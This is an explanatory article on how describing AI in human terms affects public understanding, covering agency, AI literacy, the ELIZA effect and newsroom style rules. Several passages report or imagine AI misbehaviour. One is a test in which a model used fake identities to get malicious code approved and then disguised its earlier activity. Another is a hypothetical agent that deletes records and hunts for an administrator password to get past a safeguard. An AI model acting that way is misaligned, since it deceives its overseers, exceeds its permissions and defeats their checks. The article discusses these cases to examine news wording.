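# How describing AI in human terms shapes public understanding and AI literacy

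## What it means to describe AI in human terms

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to things that are not human, such as animals, storms, cars and computer programs. The habit is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, used psychological terms for their operations because he found them convenient, but added that he meant only mechanical action.

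Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often leave out Babbage's caveat. Companies advertise systems that "reason", reporters write that a chatbot "lied", and some people who warn of AI's dangers say systems might "want" to take over. Critics hold that such wording gives the public false beliefs about the machines and hides the people responsible for them. Defenders reply that it is the best short description of what the newest systems do, or the only one that people without technical training will understand. The two sides often mean different things by the same words, especially "agent".

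### Wording, design and inference

Anthropomorphic language describes an AI system as having human traits such as thoughts, feelings, intentions or the power to act on its own initiative. Anthropomorphic design makes the system itself seem human, for example by having a chatbot say "I" or speak in a warm voice. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) made this distinction in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They studied description because journalists, politicians and copy-editors strongly influence which metaphors spread.

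A person's beliefs about a system are distinct from both its design and the words used to describe it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely giving way, though the design is the same. Mind attribution is the extent to which a person believes that a system has mental capacities such as reasoning, intending or feeling.

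An experiment that gives a chatbot a friendlier voice tests design, so its result is not evidence of how a newspaper headline describing a chatbot in human terms affects readers. Outside the laboratory, design and description are harder to separate. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "apologised" may only be copying what appeared on the screen.

### The kinds of wording

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Nanna Inie, who studies how people use AI in knowledge work, are among the most persistent critics of this language. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, sort it into three kinds:

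- **Cognition and emotion.** This is the most prominent kind. It covers verbs such as "think" and "understand", nouns such as "reasoning" and "skills", and even words for mental failure. To write that a model "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention.
- **The system as actor.** An example is "ChatGPT helps the students", where the students are in fact using ChatGPT.
- **Communication.** A user "asked" the system something and it "told" the user something, or "lied". Bender and Inie object that these verbs imply an ability to understand what someone has said and a wish to reply.

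Many words belong to more than one kind. Inie and colleagues point out that "deciding" casts a computer as both an actor and a thinker. Their earlier scheme had a separate class for biological metaphors, such as "neural nets". To check whether a verb implied a mind, they looked it up in FrameNet, a database of the roles that words assign to their subjects and objects. "Imagine" takes a "Cognizer" as its subject, so a sentence in which a computer imagines something counts as anthropomorphic.

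Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender have since extended the list to eight categories. Glessmer (2026) summarises them in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. The list now includes human roles ("tutor", "assistant"), names and pronouns, and comes with suggested replacements. The definition is so broad that even "artificial intelligence" and "speech recognition" count as anthropomorphic. The classification can help identify anthropomorphic language, but it cannot be used to determine which words mislead people, because that depends on how readers interpret them.

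### How language models and AI agents work

To judge whether a word misleads, readers need some idea of what it describes. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Developers first train it to predict text. The training software feeds the model a passage, and the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris", the software adjusts the weights slightly to give "Paris" a higher probability. This adjustment reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log *p* is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Developers repeat this step across trillions of tokens.

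After this first stage, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers, people or other software score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its helpful first-person voice, comes from this later training. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), reinforcement learning arguably also makes language models behave in a more coherently goal-directed way.

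"It just predicts the next word" accurately describes the first stage of training but only partly describes the finished system. It also does not explain what happens inside the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues accept this as evidence of learned structure but deny that it establishes understanding in the human sense, partly because a model does not always use the information that researchers can decode from it.

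An AI agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a signal that the task is complete or the loop reaches a limit on time or cost. People supply the goal and the tools, but nobody writes the steps in advance.

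Those steps can be unwanted. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cyber-security test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and attempted to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity so that the activity looked harmless. Such an episode is hard to report without verbs like "attempted", which is one reason the argument about wording has become more pressing.

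### Three senses of agency

In computing, "agent" is a technical label. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) quotes a software-engineering workshop that describes agentic systems by their "goal-directed autonomy, reasoning, tool use, interaction, and continuous evolution". The paper warns that agency means something rather different in philosophy and ethics. Agency in general is the capacity to act, but writers on AI may use the word to mean goal-directed behaviour, conscious intention or moral responsibility.

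The least demanding sense of agency is goal-directed behaviour, which means producing actions that lead towards an objective. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats such action as one of three conditions for "functional agency", and observes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency in AI systems than people do for agency in humans. In an example from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a robot can find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

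According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an action is intentional when the agent's own mental states, such as desires and beliefs, cause it in the right way. In everyday usage, conscious intention also tends to imply that the agent is aware of what it intends to do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that AI agents appear to lack genuine agency because they are not known to have mental states of the traditional kind. Some philosophers reject the standard theory as too strict, because simple organisms seem to act without any such states.

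Moral responsibility is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to answer for what one does. Fourie separates it from legal agency, which does not require a mind. A corporation, for example, can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. A legislature could in principle give an AI system some legal standing even if no one believed the system had a conscience.

Suppose a bank's analysts train a model on past loans to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, and the managers set a cut-off of 90 percent. The model outputs 84 percent for one applicant, and the bank's software sends a refusal. The sentence "the AI decided to reject the loan" is roughly true as a statement about goal-directed behaviour, since the system sorted the application according to its objective. Even that may overstate what the system did, because a fixed scoring formula meets only the first of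 three criteria from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders that Fourie sets out: interaction with the environment, the ability to change state without an outside trigger, and the ability to change one's own rules.

"Decided", however, is a word that people mostly use about one another. A reader may therefore attribute conscious intention to the system, as if it had weighed the applicant's case, could have chosen differently and meant the outcome. The reader may then easily hold the system morally responsible, because people usually blame whoever makes a decision. This account leaves out the managers who chose 90 percent. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

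Readers of the sentence need not move from behaviour to intention to blame. Many people say that the computer "decided" to restart without believing that it meant them any harm. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Experiments are needed to show how often readers go on to infer intention and assign blame.

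### AI literacy, misconceptions and disputed beliefs

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to understand, judge and use AI systems. The usual reference, a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, defines it as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it effectively, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Even this definition describes AI in human terms, since both "communicate" and "collaborate" would fail Bender and Inie's test. Some studies measure literacy with objective tests, and others ask people how much they know, though people can be confident and wrong about this. Literacy differs from AI receptivity, which is a person's willingness to use AI or have it used for them, and from reliance, which is how often a person goes along with what an AI system tells them.

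The claim that wording lowers AI literacy requires a standard for what counts as a misconception. A misconception is a belief that conflicts with well-established facts about how a system works or what it can do. Examples include the beliefs that a human employee types ChatGPT's replies and that an LLM can only repeat sentences from its training data. Misconceptions can lead people to overestimate or underestimate what AI can do.

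Beliefs about AI minds are harder to judge as right or wrong. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted before ChatGPT existed, in which 82 percent of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that then-current AI systems were conscious, while about 3 percent accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median estimates were a 1 percent chance that AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024 and a 70 percent chance that it would exist by 2100. A person who is certain that today's chatbots have feelings is therefore overconfident and holds a belief that most experts reject. The belief is still disputed, because science has no accepted theory of consciousness to check it against.

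Researchers disagree about words such as "know" and "understand" for a different reason. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, whose work Freire and colleagues discuss, credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Mariel Goddu and colleagues reply that LLMs do not know anything in the human sense, and that saying otherwise is dangerous. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as knowing. Researchers who score the survey statement "ChatGPT understands my question" as simply false are therefore taking a side.

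### Why people read minds into machines

The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that key words in the user's sentence trigger rules for taking the sentence apart, and other rules then assemble a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program finds the pattern "you … me" and puts the word in between into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you", though no part of the program represents what hatred is.

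Weizenbaum's best-known ELIZA script imitated a psychotherapist because he wanted a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) explains. A psychiatrist who says "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco" does not seem ignorant of fishing. The researchers got the original code running again after some 60 years, and it reproduced Weizenbaum's published conversation almost exactly. The illusion was in some ways an accident. Weizenbaum built the program to study communication between people and machines, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended it as a chatbot.

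People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. Users wanted to be alone with the program, and therapists proposed automated therapy, according to lecture notes in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*. Some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Apprich's *Talking Machines* quotes Weizenbaum's later remark that very short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now call it the ELIZA effect when users read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. The story is weak evidence because it rests largely on Weizenbaum's own recollections, and nobody measured how many users were taken in or for how long. Still, it shows that users can respond to a program as if it had a mind without headlines encouraging them to.

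People also attribute human traits to things that don't use language. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described scenes of pursuit, conflict and escape. Some scholars suggest that evolution favoured minds that detect too many agents rather than too few, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator may be fatal.

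That account explains why the tendency exists, but not why it varies so much. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo took up the variation in *On seeing human* (2007), which remains the standard psychological theory. They proposed three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from that knowledge whenever it comes to mind and seems to fit. Fluent conversation brings it to mind very easily, since until recently only humans could produce it.
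- **Effectance motivation.** People want to explain and predict the things they deal with. A user who has no idea how an LLM works can still form expectations by asking what a person would do.
- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more likely to find it in things that are not human.

Anthropomorphic wording most directly affects the first of these. Reading the word "assistant" or "thinks" brings knowledge about humans to mind before the reader has any contact with the system. The theory also predicts that the same sentence will affect people differently, depending on how lonely they are and how much they already know about computers. An average effect across all readers could hide much of this variation.

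Human terms can also mislead the people who build AI systems. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after the mental ability they were supposed to produce. He wrote that a researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the research was meant to show and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". Bender and Inie also quote his remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding.

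McDermott was concerned about researchers fooling themselves. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes how the names researchers choose also affect press coverage. Researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading or question answering. When a program gets a high score, a headline reports that computers are getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell wrote then that machines remained far from the general abilities those names describe, and systems have improved enormously since. Her point about names still holds, because a score on a reading test is evidence about reading only if the test actually measures that skill.

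### How common the wording is in the news

To see how often news writing describes AI as thinking or wanting, Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith searched the News on the Web corpus, a collection of more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries. They looked for mental verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows" with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject. Their study, "Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence", appeared in *Technical Communication Quarterly* in November 2025. Iowa State University, where Aune and Mackiewicz teach, gives an account of it in SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026).

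The researchers found that anthropomorphism is much less common in news writing than people suppose. The verb they found most often with "AI" was "needs", at 661 uses, and with "ChatGPT" it was "knows", at 32. They judged many of the 661 uses not to be anthropomorphic. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" means that people must train it. Others, such as "AI needs to understand the real world", came closer to describing a person, so the researchers concluded that anthropomorphism is a matter of degree. They suggested that Associated Press guidance against attributing human emotions to AI models may have helped limit it.

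Bender and Inie would count differently, since they list "AI systems need more and more power every year" as an example of wording that makes the system the actor and obscures the people who build and use it. Research teams can disagree about whether a verb such as "need" is harmless or misleading, so any estimate of how common anthropomorphic language is depends on the definition used.

The raw totals are also hard to interpret. Most of the 20 billion words have nothing to do with AI, so the useful figure would be the share of sentences about AI that contain such a verb. And a search for mental verbs with two particular subjects passes over a great deal:

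- other subjects, such as "the chatbot", "the model", "Claude" or "it";
- nouns and adjectives, such as "reasoning", "hallucination" and "intelligent";
- job titles, such as "assistant", "tutor" and "co-worker";
- verbs of action or speech, such as "helps", "refuses", "lied" and "took over".

Searching for particular verbs can both miss descriptions of AI in human terms and pick up text that doesn't present AI as human-like. The video title "AI says why it will kill us all", quoted by Raza and Meghji (2025) in *Anthropomorphizing AI*, gives a system speech, a motive and a plan, but a search for verbs of thinking or knowing would miss it. Raza and Meghji collected 1,782 YouTube titles and descriptions by searching for "chatgpt says", "chatgpt thinks" and "ai says", and labelled 1,141 of them anthropomorphic. Because the sample came from those searches, the proportion can't be generalized to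 YouTube as a whole. The other 641 turned up in the same searches but did not present AI as human-like once the researchers considered the whole text.

One alternative is to measure the whole sentence. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduced a method that hides the system's name and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would best fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of the probability of a human pronoun, such as "he" or "she", divided by the probability of "it". A score above zero means that the sentence reads as if it were about a person. This method picks up human-like framing that a list of verbs would miss. Its weakness is that the language model was trained on text in which people already describe AI in human terms, so its estimates shift as people's sense of what sounds human changes.

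How often human terms for AI appear is a poor guide to how much they influence readers, because a corpus count gives a headline seen by millions the same weight as a line in a trade newsletter. Aune and colleagues left open whether rare uses have an outsized effect on how people think about AI.

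## The case for taking human terms out

Critics who want human terms out of writing about AI object to what the words imply, so their case does not depend on how often journalists use them. They argue that human terms overstate what a system can do and shift attention from the company to the system, so readers trust the system more than its record justifies. They add that people who get used to thinking of software as someone may grant it a moral standing for which there is no evidence.

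Each step combines a point about meaning, which argument can settle, with a claim about how readers react, which needs testing. For example, "lied" by definition implies an intention to deceive, but only research on readers can show whether the word makes them believe there was one.

The critics stress different steps. According to Glessmer, Bender and Inie's *First Monday* paper with Peter Zukerman lists four risks: misplaced trust, overestimation that spreads from one ability to another, confusion about who is accountable, and harm that falls more heavily on some groups. In *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) mainly address anthropomorphic design. They oppose "gratuitous" human-like features in chatbots and voice assistants, and also ask developers to describe their products carefully. The philosopher Adriana Placani (2024)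 concentrates on moral judgement, and Brookings on the wording of laws and government contracts. Freire and colleagues sort twenty-one concerns into five groups, and are more willing than Bender and Inie to keep some human terms.

### Overstated abilities

A tester who gives a model a hundred reading questions observes its outputs and score. Saying that the model understands what it reads adds a claim about what produced the score. Freire and colleagues prefer to write that a system's output contains an answer rather than that the system knows it, because the first wording doesn't imply an inner state of understanding.

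The critics also claim that readers infer abilities that nobody has tested. Someone who sees that a chatbot writes well may suppose that it can give sound health advice. A user who thinks of training as a kind of reading would also expect a chatbot to know what it was trained on, since a person who has read a book can usually say so. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* explains that this expectation is wrong, because the developer discards the training data and the model has no access to it afterwards. Google's Gemini is therefore no better a source on its own training data than on ChatGPT's.

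Human terms may mislead experts too. Kambhampati and colleagues, whose work Freire and colleagues discuss, object to calling the text a model generates before its answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They argue that these labels have led even specialists to overrate models and pursue questionable research, and they propose "intermediate computations" instead. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are becoming more common in work on LLMs. This trend is only weak evidence of what researchers believe about the models.

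How much a human term exaggerates also depends on the system it describes. Bender and Inie write that human terms oversell a product that is "likely to under-deliver". This is a prediction about performance, so writers have to check it for each task. A phrase that exaggerated what a model could do in 2021 may accurately describe what a much stronger model does now.

### From the company to the system

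The sentence "the AI decided to reject the loan" leaves out the bank managers who set the cut-off. According to Brookings, such wording also hides the people who choose the training data, the objective and the setting in which an organisation uses the output. "AI makes a decision" also merges two events, the software producing an output and an institution deciding to act on it.

Abercrombie and colleagues argue more radically that an agent must have intentions and be animate, and that something without agency cannot be responsible for what it produces. By that definition, the term "conversational agent" is a mistake regardless of how readers interpret it. But the definition concerns conscious intention, so it does not contradict computer scientists who call a system an agent because its behaviour is goal-directed.

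*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticizes news coverage of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, which generated disturbing replies in conversations with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose in early 2023. The essay argues that reporters spent a week on stories about Sydney's "feelings" when they should have asked Microsoft why it had rushed out an unready product. It makes a similar criticism of the coverage of Nazi content from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. These cases are consistent with the critics' account but don't prove it. A chatbot that professes love makes a better story than a company that skips testing, so the chatbot's behavior might have dominated the news whatever words reporters used.

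Describing AI in human terms may also benefit the news outlets and companies that do it. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the American privacy group EPIC, collects headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" and suggests that outlets may write them to attract more views. Freire and colleagues report that the term "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", is used for presenting a product as human-like in a way that misleads people about its abilities and harms.

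Critics can be as suspicious of frightening stories about AI as they are of friendly ones. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) accuses two *Wall Street Journal* reporters of passing on interpretations of AI behaviour that came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It describes the resulting coverage as evidence of a public relations campaign. Reporters should tell readers when a developer is the source of a claim about its own product. But a company's motive for describing an event as it does doesn't show whether the description is accurate.

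This step rests on the empirical claim that readers hold companies less responsible when the wording presents the AI system as the actor. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that people divided responsibility between the system and its creators differently depending on whether AI was described as an agent or an instrument.

### Misplaced trust

Placani argues that people trust a friend partly because the friend may be moved by knowing that someone depends on them, whereas an AI system "lacks the capacity to be moved by trust or a sense ...". People can rely on it, as they rely on a ladder, but asking whether the system itself is trustworthy treats it as a moral actor. Placani calls this a fallacy and warns that it also distorts judgements of responsibility. In an example from Freire and colleagues, blaming a crash on a self-driving car's "poor judgment" leaves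 out the developers, the company and the operators.

Official documents and ethics guidelines still use human terms such as "trustworthy AI". *The Ethics of Terminology* (Deroy, 2023) examines the reasons institutions might give for this, ranging from claims about what AI is to arguments from law, communication and psychology.

Placani's claim about the meaning of trust, even if correct, doesn't show that human terms make people rely on AI more. Freire and colleagues set out an argument by Marchegiani that separates empirical from philosophical claims and concludes that conversational AI is likely to undermine users' autonomy. The empirical premise is that talking with conversational AI is likely to give users false beliefs about the system's human attributes. The philosophical premise is that such beliefs undermine autonomy, because people apply the norms of human relationships to software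 and their actions no longer reflect what they really intend. Studies of chatbot users could support the empirical premise, but they would not show that reading about chatbots in human terms has the same effect.

The effect may also depend on the word. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to. If wording produces those beliefs, "the model knows" could be riskier than "the model is sad", though critics object to both.

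Bender and Inie are especially worried about people prone to delusions. They cite a 2025 study that links lower AI literacy to greater receptivity to AI, and they see careful language as a way to raise literacy. Freire and colleagues share the general concern but concede that few of the studies they reviewed directly manipulated anthropomorphic framing, which makes its effect hard to estimate.

### Moral standing without evidence

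In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with the company's LaMDA chatbot and suggested that it was sentient. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, treat such claims as part of a wider tendency to describe language software in human terms. They point out that the qualities under discussion, such as feelings and personhood, all presuppose consciousness. A thermometer registers the temperature without experiencing warmth, and a model can likewise output sentences about joy without feeling any. Shardlow and Przybyła also use integrated information theory, one theory of consciousness, to argue that a model with LaMDA's architecture cannot be conscious. That conclusion depends on the theory, which scientists dispute.

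Lemoine is a poor example of someone misled by headlines, because he had worked with the system itself and attributed his belief in its sentience to his religious convictions.

Freire and colleagues describe how users who take a chatbot's displays of emotion as real may feel guilty about neglecting it, or regard its deletion as an injury to someone. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts related to mental health from a Reddit community for Replika, a companion chatbot, and found that some users put what they took to be the chatbot's needs ahead of their own. The sample consisted of people who chose to post, so it cannot show how common this is. Because Replika is designed as a companion, the posts are also better evidence about anthropomorphic design than about language in the press. In November 2026 the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio argued that describing AI in human terms had confused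 a debate about whether anyone can torture a language model.

A first-person sentence from a chatbot, or a headline about what a model "wants", is not evidence that anyone is there to be harmed. But removing mental terms does not show that no system could have experiences. Freire and colleagues leave open the possibility of artificial minds quite unlike human ones. If researchers found evidence of experience in a machine, a ban on all mental terms would make it hard to report.

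### How Bender and Inie rewrite a sentence

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, turn their criticism into practical advice. The writer says what people build or use the system for, makes people the actors, and drops metaphors of thought. Where no person fits as the subject, the writer can choose a verb that implies less, such as "display" instead of "reveal". Some of their replacements are single terms and others recast the whole phrase:

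| Common wording | Bender and Inie's replacement |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| goal | success condition |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

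Bender and Inie's reasoning is clearest in their change from "good at" to "good for". Calling a chatbot "good at" summarising suggests it has a skill, while "good for" leads the reader to ask who needs the summary and what they will do with it. Bender and Inie offer no replacements for emotion words because they think there is nothing for such words to describe. They warn that people use these words without noticing, as when someone writes that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task or that a user had to "coax" it.

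Abercrombie and colleagues apply a similar method to a chatbot's output. In their example, a user asks about the feeling of sun on the skin. The reply states that the system has no body or emotions, but it still sounds human because it uses "I" and says that "I" understand that many people enjoy the sensation. Their version removes the first person and attributes the point about people's enjoyment to the data behind the model.

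Brookings similarly advises legislators to describe systems with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and to keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could specify that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm, trained by a particular developer on specified data, with defined thresholds. The same precision helps governments buy software, because an official cannot easily test whether a product "sees an apple" but can test it against stated image conditions and a permitted error rate.

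Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for systems that take actions. Such a tool can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy, while people still set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. The term keeps more human language than Bender and Inie would, since they want to replace both "goal" and "agent". Freire and colleagues also accept mental terms as shorthand if the writer makes clear that the comparison is only functional. They warn that swapping words is not enough. "The model was trained" sounds less human than "the model learned", but it also leaves out who chose the data and the objective.

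### Three sentences rewritten

A reporter following Bender and Inie's method could replace "The airline's chatbot lied to a customer about refunds" with "A customer used the airline's chatbot to look up its refund rules, and the output was wrong." The new sentence no longer attributes an intention to deceive to the chatbot, and it includes what the customer needed from the airline's product. "Wrong" is also more precise than Bender and Inie's phrase "undesirable output", which would cover an insult as well as a false statement. They chose that vague phrase because the system produces true and false text by the same process, and only the people reading it can tell the difference.

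The rewrite can lose a distinction. Suppose the chatbot had retrieved the correct rules and then output different ones that made a sale more likely. "Wrong" would describe both this case and a gap in the data, though the airline would need to fix them differently. Brookings makes a similar complaint about "hallucination", which lumps together missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. Other writers have proposed "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. These are also metaphors, and a reporter who knows the cause can state it instead.

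The method works better on "An AI turned down 300 job applicants." A writer could change this to "The retailer turned down 300 job applicants whose CVs scored below a minimum set by its managers. Software from an outside supplier calculated the scores." Readers now know who could change the minimum, whom an applicant might challenge, and that a second company was involved. Most of the extra work is reporting, since the writer must find out who set the minimum and who supplied the software. Readers might also think that a manager considered each application. If none did, the article needs to add that nobody at the retailer read them.

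The hardest case is "An AI agent went rogue and deleted a company's customer records." In *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, Lewis recommends "company accidentally miscodes AI tool" as a duller but accurate alternative to saying that AI went rogue. This wording names the company and removes the suggestion of rebellion, but it is accurate only if someone wrote faulty code. Nobody writes an agent's steps in advance, so the company may have made no coding error. "Miscodes" could lead readers to think that a programmer can find the bad line and correct it.

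A more careful version would read, "A company used an AI agent to free up disk space and gave it permission to delete any file. The model output a command that erased the customer records, and the software ran it without a person's approval. Nobody had requested the deletion." This version shows two human choices, the broad permission and the missing approval step, and makes clear that no person chose the deletion. It uses 43 words, compared with 11 in the original.

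Even the longer version falls short if the episode has several steps. Suppose a safeguard blocked the deletion and the model then output commands to find an administrator's password, log in with it and try again. A list of commands would be correct, but readers would have to work out that the later ones served to get around the safeguard. "Success condition" does not help much, because the condition the company set was freeing disk space, and it had never asked for a way past the safeguard.

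### What newsrooms have adopted

In February 2023, early in the ChatGPT boom, the American journalism institute Poynter was already telling reporters covering the new tools not to anthropomorphize them (Poynter, 2023).

The Associated Press (AP) matters more than most publishers because many other newsrooms follow its stylebook. The 58th edition, released in May 2026, has an expanded chapter on AI. In *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, Roush (2026) reports that a new entry describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the technology's specific use. The AP therefore keeps a term that Bender and Inie want to replace, but asks for much of the information they say the term hides.

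In August, PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that the AP had been asked on Bluesky to ban "hallucinate" as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". The following month, the AP warned more broadly: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It told journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and who it could affect.

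*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the warning angered AI enthusiasts. Some specialists also found it too categorical, according to *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The AP's sentence treats four different questions as if they had the same answer. Whether a system "understands" depends partly on the word's definition, while whether it "feels" depends on whether it has experiences. The practical instructions are easier to defend because a reporter can follow them without taking a side on either question.

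*AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October 2026 column by Anika Collier Navaroli in Columbia Journalism Review, defends the AP's position. Navaroli describes a young relative who connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi because the child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password required only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment" or attained "superintelligence". Navaroli argues that stories about AI agents "going rogue" are equally overblown, and that journalists who borrow companies' human terms make the problem worse. She recommends that journalists consult colleagues trained in statistics or computer science and read critics such as Bender and Salvaggio.

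The comparison makes an AI agent seem less alarming, but it is an odd one to use in an argument against human terms because, if it fits, the agent still has a goal. The child wanted to get online and used what had worked before, and Navaroli mentions the child's "ton of motivation".

Other writers are urging journalists to go further. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in November in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, Davis argued that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threats they pose. This is a different objection from the complaint that human terms work as advertising, though a headline about a scheming machine could both exaggerate the threat and advertise the product.

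### The objection that the rewrites are clumsy

Bender and Inie admit that their replacements can be longer and "a little clunky", but they say this isn't necessarily bad, because people ought to stop and think about the technology. They also expect the awkwardness to fade, since people learn patterns of language from one another and persistent use can make an odd phrase ordinary. Some readers find technical descriptions meaningless, but Bender and Inie say that this difficulty "does not let journalists and researchers off the hook".

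This reply is convincing for laws, contracts and research papers, where a few extra words do little harm and a vague verb can cause trouble for years. It is less convincing for headlines, because a reader may move on instead of stopping to think. Some of the suggested terms also have faults besides their length. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" is partly a joke, as Bender and Inie welcome the unpleasant sound of its acronym and invite better ideas. It assumes that nobody has verified the system, which may be untrue in a particular case. The word "manipulator" also portrays the software as an unflattering kind of actor.

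Other critics object to human terms only in some contexts. Brookings grants that they may be harmless in everyday conversation and directs its advice at policy. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology quoted in Tech Policy Press, considers it normal to speak of cars and ships in human terms, but thinks people should suppress the habit when the thing they are describing is too close to human, because they then start making mistakes. On this view, a driver can say that the car "doesn't want to start", since nobody will take it literally, but a reporter should be more careful with a chatbot that produces fluent English.

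### When no human chose the step

Putting people back into the sentence becomes difficult when no person decided on the action. For example, Navaroli's column refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models. The phrase makes a company the actor, as Bender and Inie recommend. A reader who knew nothing else could conclude that OpenAI's staff had deliberately broken into Hugging Face's computers, though the column later discusses the event alongside other safety failures.

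Lewis answers that people design and build AI and "are responsible for its actions". This claim about moral responsibility can be true even when nobody intended the result. A company that lets an agent run unsupervised with access to other people's systems may deserve blame for whatever follows. But being responsible for an outcome differs from choosing it, and a sentence that uses one verb for both will mislead readers about how the event happened. Believing that an employee ordered or coded the step would count as a misconception about AI by the same standard as any other.

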